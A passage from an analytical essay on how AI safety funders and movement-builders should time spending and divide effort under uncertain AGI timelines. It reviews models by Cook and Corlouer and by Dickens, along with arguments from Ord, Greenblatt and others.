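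Yudkowsky would discount even the 30%. He thinks a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working in a complicated, untested field has essentially no chance in practice, because so many unexpected things go wrong. That is too harsh as a general rule, since people have found workable methods in new fields before, but it is a fair warning about untested plans.

### High-variance plans

A card player who is far enough behind should take risks, because playing cautiously will lose anyway. The forum post on AI governance drew a similar lesson, giving a 75% chance that the best strategies have more variance if AGI arrives before 2030. With long timelines, a funder who badly wants a new organisation to exist can wait a couple of years for ideal founders, but with short timelines the funder should accept good ones. Governance groups should likewise start work before they fully understand what to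 do.

One reader was "extremely worried" by high-variance strategies, and thought they look good only to people who treat a forecast as a single date. The reader thought the expected harm if AI came slowly would outweigh the benefit if it came quickly. The reader also argued that moving a median forecast by two years usually changes the chance of AI arriving by any given date by only a few percentage points, too little to justify a drastic change of plan.

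The post's main author replied that big funders should keep the whole distribution in mind, but that individuals and small organisations find this too demanding and do better to set a deadline for solving their part of the problem. The author accepted that taking high-variance bets was bad advice for some people, but thought the governance community was too cautious. Many of the bets the author had in mind were fairly mild, such as funding a quite good project instead of waiting for a better one.

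The reader's estimate of a few percentage points suits a forecast spread over many decades, but some forecasts are now much narrower. The probability Kokotajlo gives to an arrival before 2029 roughly doubled between the spring and November, and someone whose forecast has moved that far can reasonably change plans. The reader's main objection still holds, because even Kokotajlo's November forecast leaves a substantial chance that the world continues past 2028 and has to live with the results of what people did in a hurry.

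How much that matters depends on the damage. In the invented example, suppose the urgent work is a bold plan that also adds *d* percentage points to the risk if timelines turn out to be long. Its expected benefit is then

*0.288 − 0.4d*

The bold plan is worse than patient work if *d* is more than 0.22, and does more harm than good if *d* is more than 0.72. Its best possible result is a cut of 2 points, so a side effect about a ninth as large is enough to make patient work the better choice.

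An imperfect founder mostly wastes money, and the funder can stop paying. Other risks are harder to undo. A movement that persuaded its students to drop out, spent its reserves and broke off relations with the AI companies would be in poor shape if AI arrived in 2035. One reader of Ladish's post warned that schemes such as psychological warfare against OpenAI would probably backfire.

Boldness also makes sense only for people who think they are losing. If the chance of catastrophe is 95%, even a clumsy intervention can make things only slightly worse, but if it is 10%, a reckless plan endangers the majority of worlds that are already on course to survive. A colleague of Yudkowsky's noted in 2022 that most people working full time on alignment were far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. They should therefore be more cautious than a card player with only one or two outs left.

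### Acting alone

Nobody controls the AI safety movement the way a Magic player controls their side of the game. One reader of Ladish's post doubted that the approach would scale, and imagined 100 people without shared leadership, each pursuing their own outs and often working against each other. One might try to win a company's trust while another organised a protest outside its offices.

Private judgement is especially dangerous when one person can start a plan alone. Suppose ten people each consider a harmful plan, such as leaking a confidential document, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it will help. If they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Playing to your outs makes it worse, because people who believe everyone is otherwise doomed will accept weaker evidence that a drastic plan might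 work.

A reader with a similar worry expected the post to have a good effect on most people, but thought that a few exceptions could outweigh them, since doing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That is only partly reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway still killed more than a dozen people.

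People who act separately can also all make the same choice and leave gaps. The FAQ post describes a case where most funders correctly judge one area to be more important than another, so each gives all their money to it without checking how much the other receives. The next grant might then do more good in the neglected area. Ord similarly thinks that an individual can reasonably specialise in one timeline, but that it is a mistake to treat that timeline as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

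A funder considering a bold plan can reduce both problems by first asking what others are already funding and whether anyone has considered the plan and rejected it. If several well-informed people turned it down, their judgement is evidence that it is worse than it looks. This check matters most for plans that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a company's secrets, where people should not rely on their own estimate that the plan is humanity's last chance. Someone who wants to spend three months testing a new course for security engineers can just start.

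## Mathematical models of when to save, build and spend

A funder with a forecast of when AI will arrive still has to decide how much to spend in the coming year. Money that stays invested can pay for more work later, but it may achieve nothing if AI arrives first. Since 2020, several people have built mathematical models of this choice that account for every possible arrival date instead of comparing only a short and a long timeline.

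*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the most detailed model, in which a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

### Money and research only

The simplest version of the model has three lines:

*dM/dt = rM − x*

*dR/dt = x^η*

*U = ∫ p(t) × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))) dt*

In the first line, capital *M* grows at the rate *r* and falls with spending *x*. In the second, spending adds to a stock of research *R*. The exponent *η* is below 1, so returns diminish. If *η* is 0.3, doubling a year's spending produces 1.23 times as much research.

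The fraction in the third line is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time *t*. It follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears 100%. The chance is 50% when research reaches *R₀*, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. *U*, the overall chance of success, is this chance multiplied by *p(t)*, the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, and added up over all dates.

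Cook and Corlouer find the best schedule numerically, but one special case has an exact solution. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't arrived already, at a rate *h*, and each unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of success. The funder should then spend a fixed share *k* of the remaining capital each year:

*k = (h − ηr) ÷ (1 − η)*

With *η* at 0.3 and capital growing by 10% a year, a funder who sees a 50% chance of AGI within eight years should spend about 8% of its capital a year. If the funder sees a 50% chance within 18 years instead, the share falls to about 1%. The share also falls when investments earn higher returns. If *h* is below 3%, waiting is always better than spending.

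### Adding influence

Research is no help if the companies building AGI ignore it. The full model therefore has a second stock, influence, which is the degree of control the funder's community has over AGI development. It can come from personal contacts or from laws. The equations become

*dM/dt = r(t)M − xᵣ − xᵢ*

*dR/dt = xᵣ^ηᵣ × R^αᵣ + λᵣR*

*dI/dt = xᵢ^ηᵢ × I^αᵢ × c(t) + λᵢI*

The subscripts separate research from influence. The *α* terms allow a stock to become easier or harder to enlarge as it grows. For example, people who are already trusted may win more trust easily. The *λ* terms are negative, so both stocks decay. The factor *c(t)* falls over time as other groups compete to influence the same developers.

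The two stocks combine into preparedness, *S*, which determines the chance of success, *Q*:

*S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

*Q = (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))^(−1)*

Here *γ* is the importance of research relative to influence, and *ρ* is how easily one can replace the other. If *ρ* is 1, plenty of research can make up for having no influence. If it is very low, the scarcer stock limits success. The funder then maximises

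*U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−d × t) dt*

where the discount rate *d* covers other disasters that would make the work useless. (Anyone copying the equations should know that one published version omits the exponent −1 from *Q*, and that both put a minus sign before the already negative *λᵢ*, which would make influence grow by itself.)

Cook supplied the inputs, after at least five minutes' thought about each and "sometimes no more".

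| Input | Cook's guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of capital, *r* | 20% a year, falling towards 8.5% | 5–40% at the start |
| Returns to research spending, *ηᵣ* | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Returns to influence spending, *ηᵢ* | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Decay of research, *λᵣ* | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 |
| Decay of influence, *λᵢ* | −0.25 | −3 to −0.15 |
| Influence per dollar, compared with 2015 | 0.6 in 2022, eventually 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.1 eventually |
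| Discount rate, *d* | 2% | 0.5–5% |

On these guesses, influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, while research takes about 23 years. A dollar also ends up buying only a fiftieth of the influence it bought in 2015, so buying influence is more urgent than funding research, even though influence doesn't last as long.

### How much to spend each year

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. Safety is "easy" if AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well, "medium" if the chance was 10% and "hard" if it was 4%. The S-curve is also steeper in the easier cases. The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030 and how much better the whole schedule is than spending 4% of capital every year.

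| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year (38% better) | 30% (39% better) | 35% (12% better) |
| 2040 | 18% (18% better) | 12% (15% better) | 6–8% (6% better) |
| 2050 | 15% (12% better) | 10% (12% better) | 5–9% (2% better) |

The ranges cover figures that differ within the essay. Research and influence each receive about half of the money. Greater difficulty raises spending if AGI is near and lowers it if AGI is far away, because a funder far from success can use the extra decades to save.

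In 2022, actual spending was far below these rates. Open Philanthropy had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, out of about $17.8 billion. If it intended a sixth of its money for AI, it was spending under 3% of that share a year. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%.

The size of the gain from doing so is less certain than the direction of the change. The LessWrong version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates a gain of 5–35% compared with the community's projected spending, while another copy gives 15–50%. When returns diminish this fast, even large mistakes can lose little of the benefit. In the special case with a 50% chance of AGI within eight years, a funder who spends 4% a year instead of the ideal 8% loses less than 5% of the benefit.

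A month after publication, Cook treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain and searched for spending schedules that do reasonably well across a wide range of possible worlds. The best fixed rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. Cook warned that the search used few samples, but a funder who doubts the inputs still has better grounds for spending 8% a year than 35%.

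Some of the model's other results are harder to trust. Cook and Corlouer added a "fire alarm", a period when everybody knows AGI is about to arrive. If funders could spend 10% of their money during a six-month warning, the chance of success rose by 36% relative to no warning. If they could spend 20% over a year, it rose by 56%. The prospect of a warning also raised the best spending rate before it, even though it would seem to be a reason to save. But in the later test, Cook expected spending to be higher without a warning.

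A reader found that the value of last-minute spending in Cook and Corlouer's model depends on the unit of money. To represent worse returns, they gave this spending a lower exponent (0.05 instead of 0.3 for research). If a funder spends $400 million a year on research, the lower exponent makes the money 22% as productive as usual when calculated in millions of dollars, but 26% more productive than usual when calculated in billions. This mistake doesn't affect the main results, which assume no warning, but it makes the 36% and 56% figures unreliable.

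### When a wager pays

In this model, a bet on a less likely timeline is a result of finding the best schedule, not an assumption the funder makes in advance. The funder is making such a bet when the best schedule involves saving heavily despite a near median date, or spending heavily despite a distant one.

Betting on long timelines can be worthwhile because the curve is S-shaped. The benefit of one more unit of preparedness is *l × Q × (1 − Q)*, which is 250 times as large when *Q*, the chance of success, is 50% as when it is 0.1%. A funder near the bottom of the curve can barely improve the outcome if AGI comes soon, but if it comes later, savings might buy enough preparedness to reach the steep part.

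In Cook and Corlouer's example, saving is best even though the median date for AGI is 2030. It helps that AGI arriving immediately would have a 0.1% chance of going well, that the discount rate is only 0.5%, and that research can largely replace influence. The funder must also be able to reach the steep part of the curve in the next few decades. One who will stay at the bottom regardless gains no particular advantage by waiting and should spend more steadily. Cook and Corlouer found that cases like their example were uncommon, and that someone who expects AGI soon should usually plan for it.

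A wager on short timelines makes sense when influence is essential and won't last. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median date for AGI is 2050 and the difficulty is medium, but research is a poor substitute for influence. If influence decays quickly or is about to become expensive, the funder should buy it now, even though AGI is probably decades away. They thought this wager deserved more study because the opportunity was temporary and might already have passed.

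The two wagers can apply to different parts of one movement's work. Contacts at a leading company may be worth little after a few years, especially if safety staff keep resigning, while a law or a generation of trained officials lasts longer. Assuming that all influence has a half-life of 2.8 years therefore exaggerates the case for hurrying into slow institutional work, and may understate it for personal access.

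### Dickens's models of giving now or later

Michael Dickens, who writes about donation timing, had reached more cautious figures. The simple models in his *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (2020) favour giving later if the movement isn't growing and nobody else spends money on the problem. Faster growth or more outside spending favours giving now.

Dickens added a date for AGI in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (August 2021). In the model, making AGI safe takes an unknown amount of research, and everyone dies if AGI arrives before the research is complete. Once a decade, donors choose how much capital to spend on research and how much to invest. If AGI is friendly, they also benefit from any money left.

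With a median AGI date of 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is a century away, donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is ten years away, they spend only 5% a year in the first decade, and 1–2% after that if AGI still hasn't arrived.

Much of the gap between Dickens's 5% and Cook and Corlouer's 35% comes from different assumptions about the value of money left over when AGI arrives. In an earlier draft that assumed leftover money was worth nothing, Dickens found that donors should spend a much larger share of their money each decade, and at some points all of it. MacAskill's case for saving also depends on money staying useful after AGI arrives. Forethought, discussing that case, rejects the idea that AGI is a hard deadline for spending. Cook and Corlouer's assumption is a better fit than Dickens's for a donor who expects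 money to be useless by then.

The models also make different assumptions about how quickly money can produce research. Dickens assumes that donors can instantly turn any amount of money into research, which makes it safer to wait. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending ten times as much in one year produces only about twice as much research, so a funder who wants a lot of research has to start early.

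### Building capacity or "crunching"

Cook also designed a second model, which applies more directly to movement-building. It replaces money with capacity, *K*, a stock of people, skills, trust, knowledge and funds that can grow. The community can reinvest its capacity or spend it on direct work, *C*, such as installing safety measures in current systems or asking policymakers for favours. Cook called this second use "crunching":

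*dK/dt = rK − x*

*dC/dt = c(t) × x^η − λC*

The chance of success is another S-curve, a function of *C*. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first, and growth eventually slows to 20%. Direct work becomes outdated quickly. With *λ* at 0.5, only 37% of its value remains after two years.

The best plan was to spend 5–10% of capacity a year on crunching if the median AGI date was 2030, and at most about 3% if it was 2040 or 2050. These low rates depend on a forecast with almost no probability of AGI in the first few years. Cook noted that any real chance of AGI in those years would raise the initial rate.

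In the model, the community also crunches hardest after the single most likely arrival date for AGI. One reader found this so counterintuitive that it might discredit the model, but the arithmetic is reasonable. Waiting a year makes it less likely that AGI is still to come, but a later effort can still do more good in total if capacity grows faster than the yearly probability of arrival falls.

In the spring, Kokotajlo's forecast was 35% for the presidential term that starts in 2029 and 13% for the next, so the yearly probability falls by about 22% a year between the two. Capacity would have to grow by 28% a year to offset that. The field's technical workforce has been growing by about 26% a year, which suggests that direct work should peak in roughly the early 2030s. In November, Kokotajlo put more than half the probability before 2029, which would make the peak come sooner.

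This doesn't justify spending the next few years mainly on student outreach, because in the model a new recruit counts as usable capacity immediately. The model is more accurate for experienced professionals and for money, which can move to direct work at short notice.

The model also assumes that crunching uses up capacity. That is true of calling in a favour from a politician, but a researcher who finishes an urgent project can still mentor somebody the following year. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, noted that many crunch-like activities also build skills that people will need later. To that extent, the model overstates how much direct work reduces later capacity.

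Dickens ran into the same difficulty after a reader of the 2021 essay asked about labour instead of money, since good workers seemed scarcer than funds. Dickens modelled a movement that had 1% of the labour capacity it needed, could increase it by 20% a year through recruiting, and expected AGI around 2050. The best plan in this model was to only build capacity until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

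This plan is an extreme bet on long timelines, since it gives up on those that end before 2050, which make up half the probability. At 20% a year, capacity takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold, and the movement's chance of success before then is too small for early research to seem worthwhile. But the plan assumes a movement can grow for decades without doing any of its actual work, even though research helps attract recruits. Dickens wasn't sure the model represented labour correctly.

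Sempere's *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, a draft that grew out of a project with the economist Philip Trammell, also tries to include both labour and capital. It divides labour between movement-building and direct work, and simulates the results over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. Those periods suit a philosophical movement that expects to last for centuries better than one that may have only two years.

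### What a better forecast is worth

If the best plan depends so much on AI timelines, funders might want to pay for better forecasts. Cook's December 2022 extension estimated how much they would gain from this. It compared a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039), taken from the forecasting site Metaculus.

If a funder went from being almost certain of the medium forecast to being almost certain of the short one, changing plans could raise the chance of success by 35–40%. After the opposite correction, the gain would be about 20%. In the capacity model, the gains were 45% and 18%. These are relative increases, so a 40% gain might mean going from a 10% chance to 14%.

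A funder gained little or nothing from adjusting the budget if their credence in the short forecast moved by less than ten percentage points. Even a move from 40% to 60% made little difference, because a funder who takes both forecasts seriously already has a plan that works fairly well for either.

It is less clear which error is worse. In the examples, missing an early arrival does more harm. But Cook also concluded that, when safety was hard, people who were highly confident in short timelines had the most to gain from checking those timelines. Someone who has spent the savings and abandoned training can't easily undo that if AGI takes another fifteen years.

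For most movement-builders, acting on their current forecast is probably more useful than spending another month refining it. The exceptions are people who are nearly certain and people whose plans have stayed the same despite a sharp change in their views. A funder who switched from Kokotajlo's spring forecast to the November one but kept the same plans is in the second group.

### One funder, or several

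Much of this assumes that one funder sets the budget for the entire field. A reader who had modelled donation timing as a game objected that several funders will respond to one another. Suppose two donors have $1 billion each and would do best to spend $200 million between them this year. If the first is impatient and spends all of that alone, the second should save. If each expects the other to pay, neither may spend enough. Knowing the best rate for the field is therefore of little use to an individual donor who doesn't know what the others will do.

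Cook replied that AI safety funders shared a goal and could reasonably count as one actor. This claim was easier to defend in 2022, when Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund supplied most of the money. It will be harder to defend if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders become large donors, since they may disagree about which risks matter and what their own companies should do.

Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest omission from their model was research funded by other people. The model can ignore this research if there is very little of it, but if there is a great deal, the funder's schedule hardly matters. A higher discount rate can represent the chance that somebody else suddenly solves the problem, but not the gradual growth of the field.

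The model also has around 40 inputs, and it assumes that spending can't change when AGI arrives. It would therefore count a successful campaign for a slowdown only as influence and leave out the extra years gained. It assumes that returns to spending follow the same curve throughout, although grantmakers may need time to find good projects. One reader suspected that a sudden large increase in spending would do harm, for instance by giving the movement a reputation for waste. The numerical method also doesn't always find the best spending schedule.

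The model's starting budget was out of date within weeks. Cook and Corlouer assumed $4 billion for AI safety, about an eighth of the $32.3 billion they attributed to effective altruism. More than half of that total was the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, which vanished when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In their sensitivity test, halving the budget cut the chance of success by 31%. Smaller budgets also favoured slower spending, because the funder had to save for longer to reach the steep part of the curve.

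### The same choice with 2026 inputs

Estimates of when AGI will arrive have changed most. In the special case, with capital growing by 10% a year, a 50% chance of AGI within two years implies spending 45% of capital a year, while Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance implies about 12%. Both rates are well above the 2022 figure of 3%, but they assume that money is worthless once AGI arrives.

They also depend on investment returns. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) used a simpler model that ignores returns and spreads donations evenly over the time available. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in five or ten years would spread half their budget over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of their starting wealth in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. For a forecast with a median of seven years and a long tail, Dickens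 calculated that a donor should give about 20% in the first year and less each year afterwards.

One reader thought leaving out returns was a serious mistake, because funds that invest in AI might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens expected about 5% after inflation, and replied that several years of exceptional returns are, if anything, a reason to expect worse ones. In the special case, saving everything is best when *r* exceeds *h ÷ η*. For a donor who uses Erdil's 20%, this means investments have to grow by about 45% a year. For a donor who sees a 50% chance of AI within two years, they have to more than triple every year. At returns of 50–100%, the first donor should save everything, while the second should still spend 20–32% a year.

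MacAskill and Manifund disagree over large donors' budgets, and their figures can be compared with the same annual rates. Manifund suggests giving away 30–50% between August 2026 and the end of 2029, which means spending roughly 10–20% of the remaining money a year. MacAskill's 5% is about 1.5% a year, which is below every rate in Cook and Corlouer's table.

New donors are harder to fit into these models, because Cook and Corlouer let money grow only in proportion to what the funder already has. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a scenario model from July, Chuzeville (2026) expects shares held by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders to become available for giving in 2028. The model projects that annual funding for AI safety, narrowly defined, will rise from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. But the field can use only $0.92 billion of that in the first year and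 can't absorb the full amount until 2033. By then, about $20 billion has been delayed or has gone elsewhere.

The jump is probably too steep. Chuzeville's model counts only the two new sources, so it leaves out the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit this year. If total spending rises from $1 billion to about $8 billion, then in Cook and Corlouer's model an extra dollar of research funding is worth about four times as much before the increase as after it, because of diminishing returns. A donor who waited would need their investments to quadruple in the meantime to have the same effect.

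The backlog also strengthens the case for training grantmakers and founders now, since they will be far more valuable in 2028 if billions of dollars are unspent for lack of competent organisations. But Chuzeville calls the model a scenario rather than a forecast, and nearly all of the money depends on the value of the two companies' shares when the owners can sell.

*We need unhobbled donors*, written before November's midterm elections, makes a political case for spending soon. It argues that a dollar in 2026 could buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, because the Trump administration was still forming its views on AI and the year's campaigns would shape what candidates ran on in 2028. In Cook and Corlouer's terms, the price of influence is about to rise. The chance to influence the midterms has passed, but donors can still influence the administration's policy and the 2028 campaigns.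 Growing public concern could make influence cheaper for a time, if politicians start looking for advice.

Newer mathematical models focus on AI companies' computing power rather than philanthropists' money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) studies when a developer should divert computing power to safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a developer with a 12-month lead that can pause once to do safety work. An early pause protects more of the later development, but its findings may no longer apply to the stronger AI systems that follow. Waiting is better only if stronger systems make the research more productive and knowledge from an earlier pause would have lost relevance.

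A funder can use the same two conditions. Experiments on the quirks of one current model meet both, since a later AI could run them faster and the results will soon be outdated. Training a regulator who will still be in office in 2030 meets neither, because stronger AI won't shorten the years it takes to gain authority, and the authority will last.

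## Dividing a portfolio under uncertainty about the date

A movement that doesn't know when AI will arrive has to divide its effort between preparing for an early date and a late one. An invented example shows what the best division depends on. A community has 30 units of effort. AI has a 30% chance of coming soon, in which case other people will supply 10 units, and a 70% chance of coming late, in which case they will supply 60. Returns are logarithmic, so an extra unit is worth less the more work there already is.

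Suppose the community spends *s* of its 30 units on the early case and the rest on the late one. Weighted by probability, one more unit is worth 0.3 ÷ (10 + *s*) in the early case and 0.7 ÷ (90 − *s*) in the late one. The community does best when these values are equal, since otherwise it could gain by moving a unit from one case to the other. They are equal when *s* is 20, so the best split is 20 units for the early case and 10 for the late one, even though the early case is less than half as likely.

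Everyone's combined effort is then 30 units for the early case and 70 for the late one, which matches the probabilities. If nobody else were working on the problem, the community would split its own effort 9 to 21. It spends 11 more units than that on the early case as a hedge, entirely because that case is neglected.

Growth, by contrast, favours spending on the late case. If trainees become mentors and organisations expand, so that each unit spent on the late case triples by the time it is needed, the best split is 8 units for the early case and 22 for the late one. Growth has then cancelled the hedge. The community still doesn't put everything into the late case, because the tripled effort also uses up the best opportunities there.

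The split is sensitive to the forecast as well:

| Chance that AI comes soon | Units for the early case if late work doesn't grow | Units for the early case if late work triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 30% | 20 | 8 |
| 50% | 30 (everything) | 20 |

If "soon" means before 2029, Erdil's forecast belongs in the top row and Kokotajlo's November forecast falls just below the bottom row. Two people who used these different forecasts but shared every other assumption could therefore recommend opposite budgets.

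A slightly wrong split loses little of the benefit, however. With a 30% chance of early arrival, a community that doesn't know whether its late work will grow could spend 14 units on the early case and 16 on the late one. That would achieve about 97% of the best possible benefit whether late work triples or doesn't grow. Spending all 30 units on the early case achieves only 60% if late work triples, and spending them all on the late case achieves 65% if it doesn't grow.

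### Hedging against an early date without betting on it

Ord makes the same distinction between a hedge and a bet in *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026. He strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for transformative AI coming early, when the world will be least ready. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly, and suspects that some are betting on an early date. His evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, though he admits it is hard to know what the whole community is doing.

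One reader of the essay disagreed, arguing that a great deal of research on problems other than alignment assumes long timelines and that almost none of it addresses how to solve those problems if AI came soon. The reader also thought that too few people were working on slowing AI down. The essay and the reader could both be right, since what people call for in public may differ from what they work on. Delaney suggested analysing how much of the community's effort goes to each timeline. Funders' published budgets don't show this, because they don't classify grants by timeline.

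Ord argues against dropping slow projects, first noting that a book with a one-in-five chance of coming too late still keeps 80% of its value. He had hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. It came out in time, and many people working on these risks have told him that it inspired them to start. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. After five years, dozens of people were already working on it and related projects, and it now has more than 10,000 members.

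Ord chose these two successes himself, so they show that slow projects can be enormously valuable but not how often they are. He guesses more modestly that, in general, a slow project remains someone's best option about half the time, which means that people should otherwise switch to something quicker. The 80% also depends on his own forecast. Anyone who gives AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2029 must expect a book begun today to keep less than half its value.

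In an interview with 80,000 Hours released in August 2026, Ord compared the situation to a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, because there would be no time to build defences. But if it makes only that plan and the volcano erupts in ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build earthworks to divert the lava.

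### Minimising regret

Ord thinks fear of regret explains part of the preference for quick projects. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of spending three and a half years on a manuscript, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher was typesetting it. He would feel terrible, but that feeling is a poor guide to whether he should have started.

Suppose a book is worth 10 if it is in time and nothing if it is late, while a quicker project is worth 6 either way. With an 80% chance of being in time, the book is worth 8 on average, so it is the better choice. But someone who wants to minimize their greatest possible regret will choose the quicker project, because they lose at most 4 by passing up the book, while they would lose 6 if they chose the book and it was late.

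If the quicker project is worth only 3, the book is the better choice even under the cautious rule, because choosing the quicker project could mean losing 7. Someone who still refuses to write the book is not minimising regret, because they are counting the regret they would feel over a wasted manuscript but not the loss if AI takes fifteen years and nobody has written the book.

Ord was responding to people who say everyone should do only work that will improve the outcome within 12 months. Wiblin, the interviewer, had not heard anybody go that far, and Ord said some of them may be exaggerating to correct a real tendency to work too slowly. But taken literally, the rule would stop a professional in another field from spending a year retraining for AI policy, and Ord thinks such retraining could well be the right move.

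### What carries over from one date to the other

Greenblatt agreed with many points in Ord's essay but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He sees more leverage there, and he also expects work on short timelines to transfer fairly well to long ones in most areas, without doing much harm. In his experience, work on long timelines is less useful if AI comes early.

Delaney's reason for the difference is that people have time to change direction if evidence shows that AI is further off than they thought, but may not if it is closer. Delaney makes an exception for community building, because nobody can rush through years of it at the end. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor add that researchers who gather to prepare for an early date can move on to other problems if that date passes.

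The invented example can include transfer. Let *t* be the share of each early unit that is still useful if AI comes late, and *g* the growth of late work. With the same 30% chance of early arrival, the best number of units for the early case is

*s = 0.3 × (60 + 30g) ÷ (g − t) − 7*

up to the full 30. A negative *t* means that early work does damage if AI comes late.

| Share of early work that carries over | Early units if late work doesn't grow | Early units if late work triples |
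|---|---|---|
| −50% | 11 | 6 |
| 0% | 20 | 8 |
| 50% | 30 (everything) | 11 |
| 100% | 30 (everything) | 15.5 |

If late work doesn't grow, Greenblatt's argument is decisive, and the whole budget should go to the early case once 27% of the early work carries over. But if late work triples, nearly half the budget should stay with the late case even when all the early work carries over. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a community has projects that compound and can't wait.

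Ord told 80,000 Hours that he agreed with many of Greenblatt's points and may have focused too much on the risk of finishing late, but that those points don't apply to everyone. A theorist may have little to gain from planning for 2040, but an official with a 50% chance of reaching a senior post in AI policy by 2035 has good reason to keep pursuing it. Greenblatt's advice was also for most people, or at least most skilled people, so it allows for such exceptions.

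Some slow work is useful even if AI comes early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives the example of a half-finished research agenda that AI systems could take over. Ord's example is Yoshua Bengio's project to find a different approach to alignment with stronger guarantees. Governments may be more willing to sign a treaty delaying superintelligence if a safer way to get the same benefits is already being developed.

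### A fellowship, a rushed campaign and a school programme

A research fellowship is useful on both short and long timelines. Its fellows produce research within months, which helps if AI comes in 2028, and if AI comes in 2040 some of them will be running the field. Their skill with one company's current models will be the least useful by then, so a director can prepare them better for the longer timeline by having them design their own experiments as well as run existing tests. The funder also takes little risk, because it can stop paying after any cohort.

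The long-term value of a rushed policy campaign is harder to predict. Suppose a group spends 2027 trying to pass a law that requires companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. If AI arrives the next year, that law may be one of the few safeguards in force. If AI arrives in 2035, the group's contacts and experience will still be useful, but the law may describe obsolete technology, or voters may have come to see AI safety as one party's cause.

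By 2035 the United States will be two presidential terms past the current one. Ord therefore advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of governments and companies. Delaney adds that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to safety advocates has a reason to plan for later dates, when lobbying might achieve more.

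A reader of Greenblatt's reply gave a more extreme example of early work doing later harm. The reader said that AI companies such as Anthropic have argued that because AI could come soon, they should get to the frontier and try to make it safe, and have then pushed the frontier forward. Another reader thought the companies would have raced whatever their justification, in which case the argument did little damage.

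In the example, if late work doesn't grow, the early budget falls from 30 units to 11 when the assumption changes from 50% carried over to 50% harm. So a campaign's planners should put some effort into limiting the harm. They could find sponsors in both parties, define the law's scope by what a system can do instead of how it works, and include a date by which legislators must review it.

School outreach contributes nothing if AI comes soon, but it is also the clearest case of work that funders can't postpone and then speed up. A 16-year-old who joins in 2027 might finish a degree in 2033, and one who joins in 2030 might finish in 2036, however much money the programme has by then. School outreach still has to compete with other slow projects, such as supporting doctoral students, who will be ready sooner. A funder who finds a full programme too slow could pay a few teachers to test a course,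 which others could expand quickly if AI turns out to be further away.

### When a public deadline passes

Some movement-builders recruit by naming a date, which makes a distant danger feel urgent. Ord warns that people will dismiss the movement if the year passes without incident. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people have heard of *AI 2027* and so many journalists reported it as a firm prediction. *AI 2027* was meant to illustrate what could happen.

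A co-author explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's view changed before they finished, but moving the story to 2028 would have meant rewriting a nearly final draft. One reader thought they should have chosen a date between 2028 and 2030 to keep the scenario relevant for longer. Another replied that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious danger that might come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

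Climate campaigners have already faced this problem. In a 2017 *Nature* essay called "Three years to safeguard our climate", seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level. The three years ran out in the week Legal Planet published *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020), and by then campaigners had already adopted another deadline.

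In October 2018 the UN's climate science panel reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. Headlines turned this range into a deadline of twelve years to avoid catastrophe. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) trace how this happened in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*. They accept that the deadline may have helped create a sense of urgency, and connect it with the school strikes and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency.

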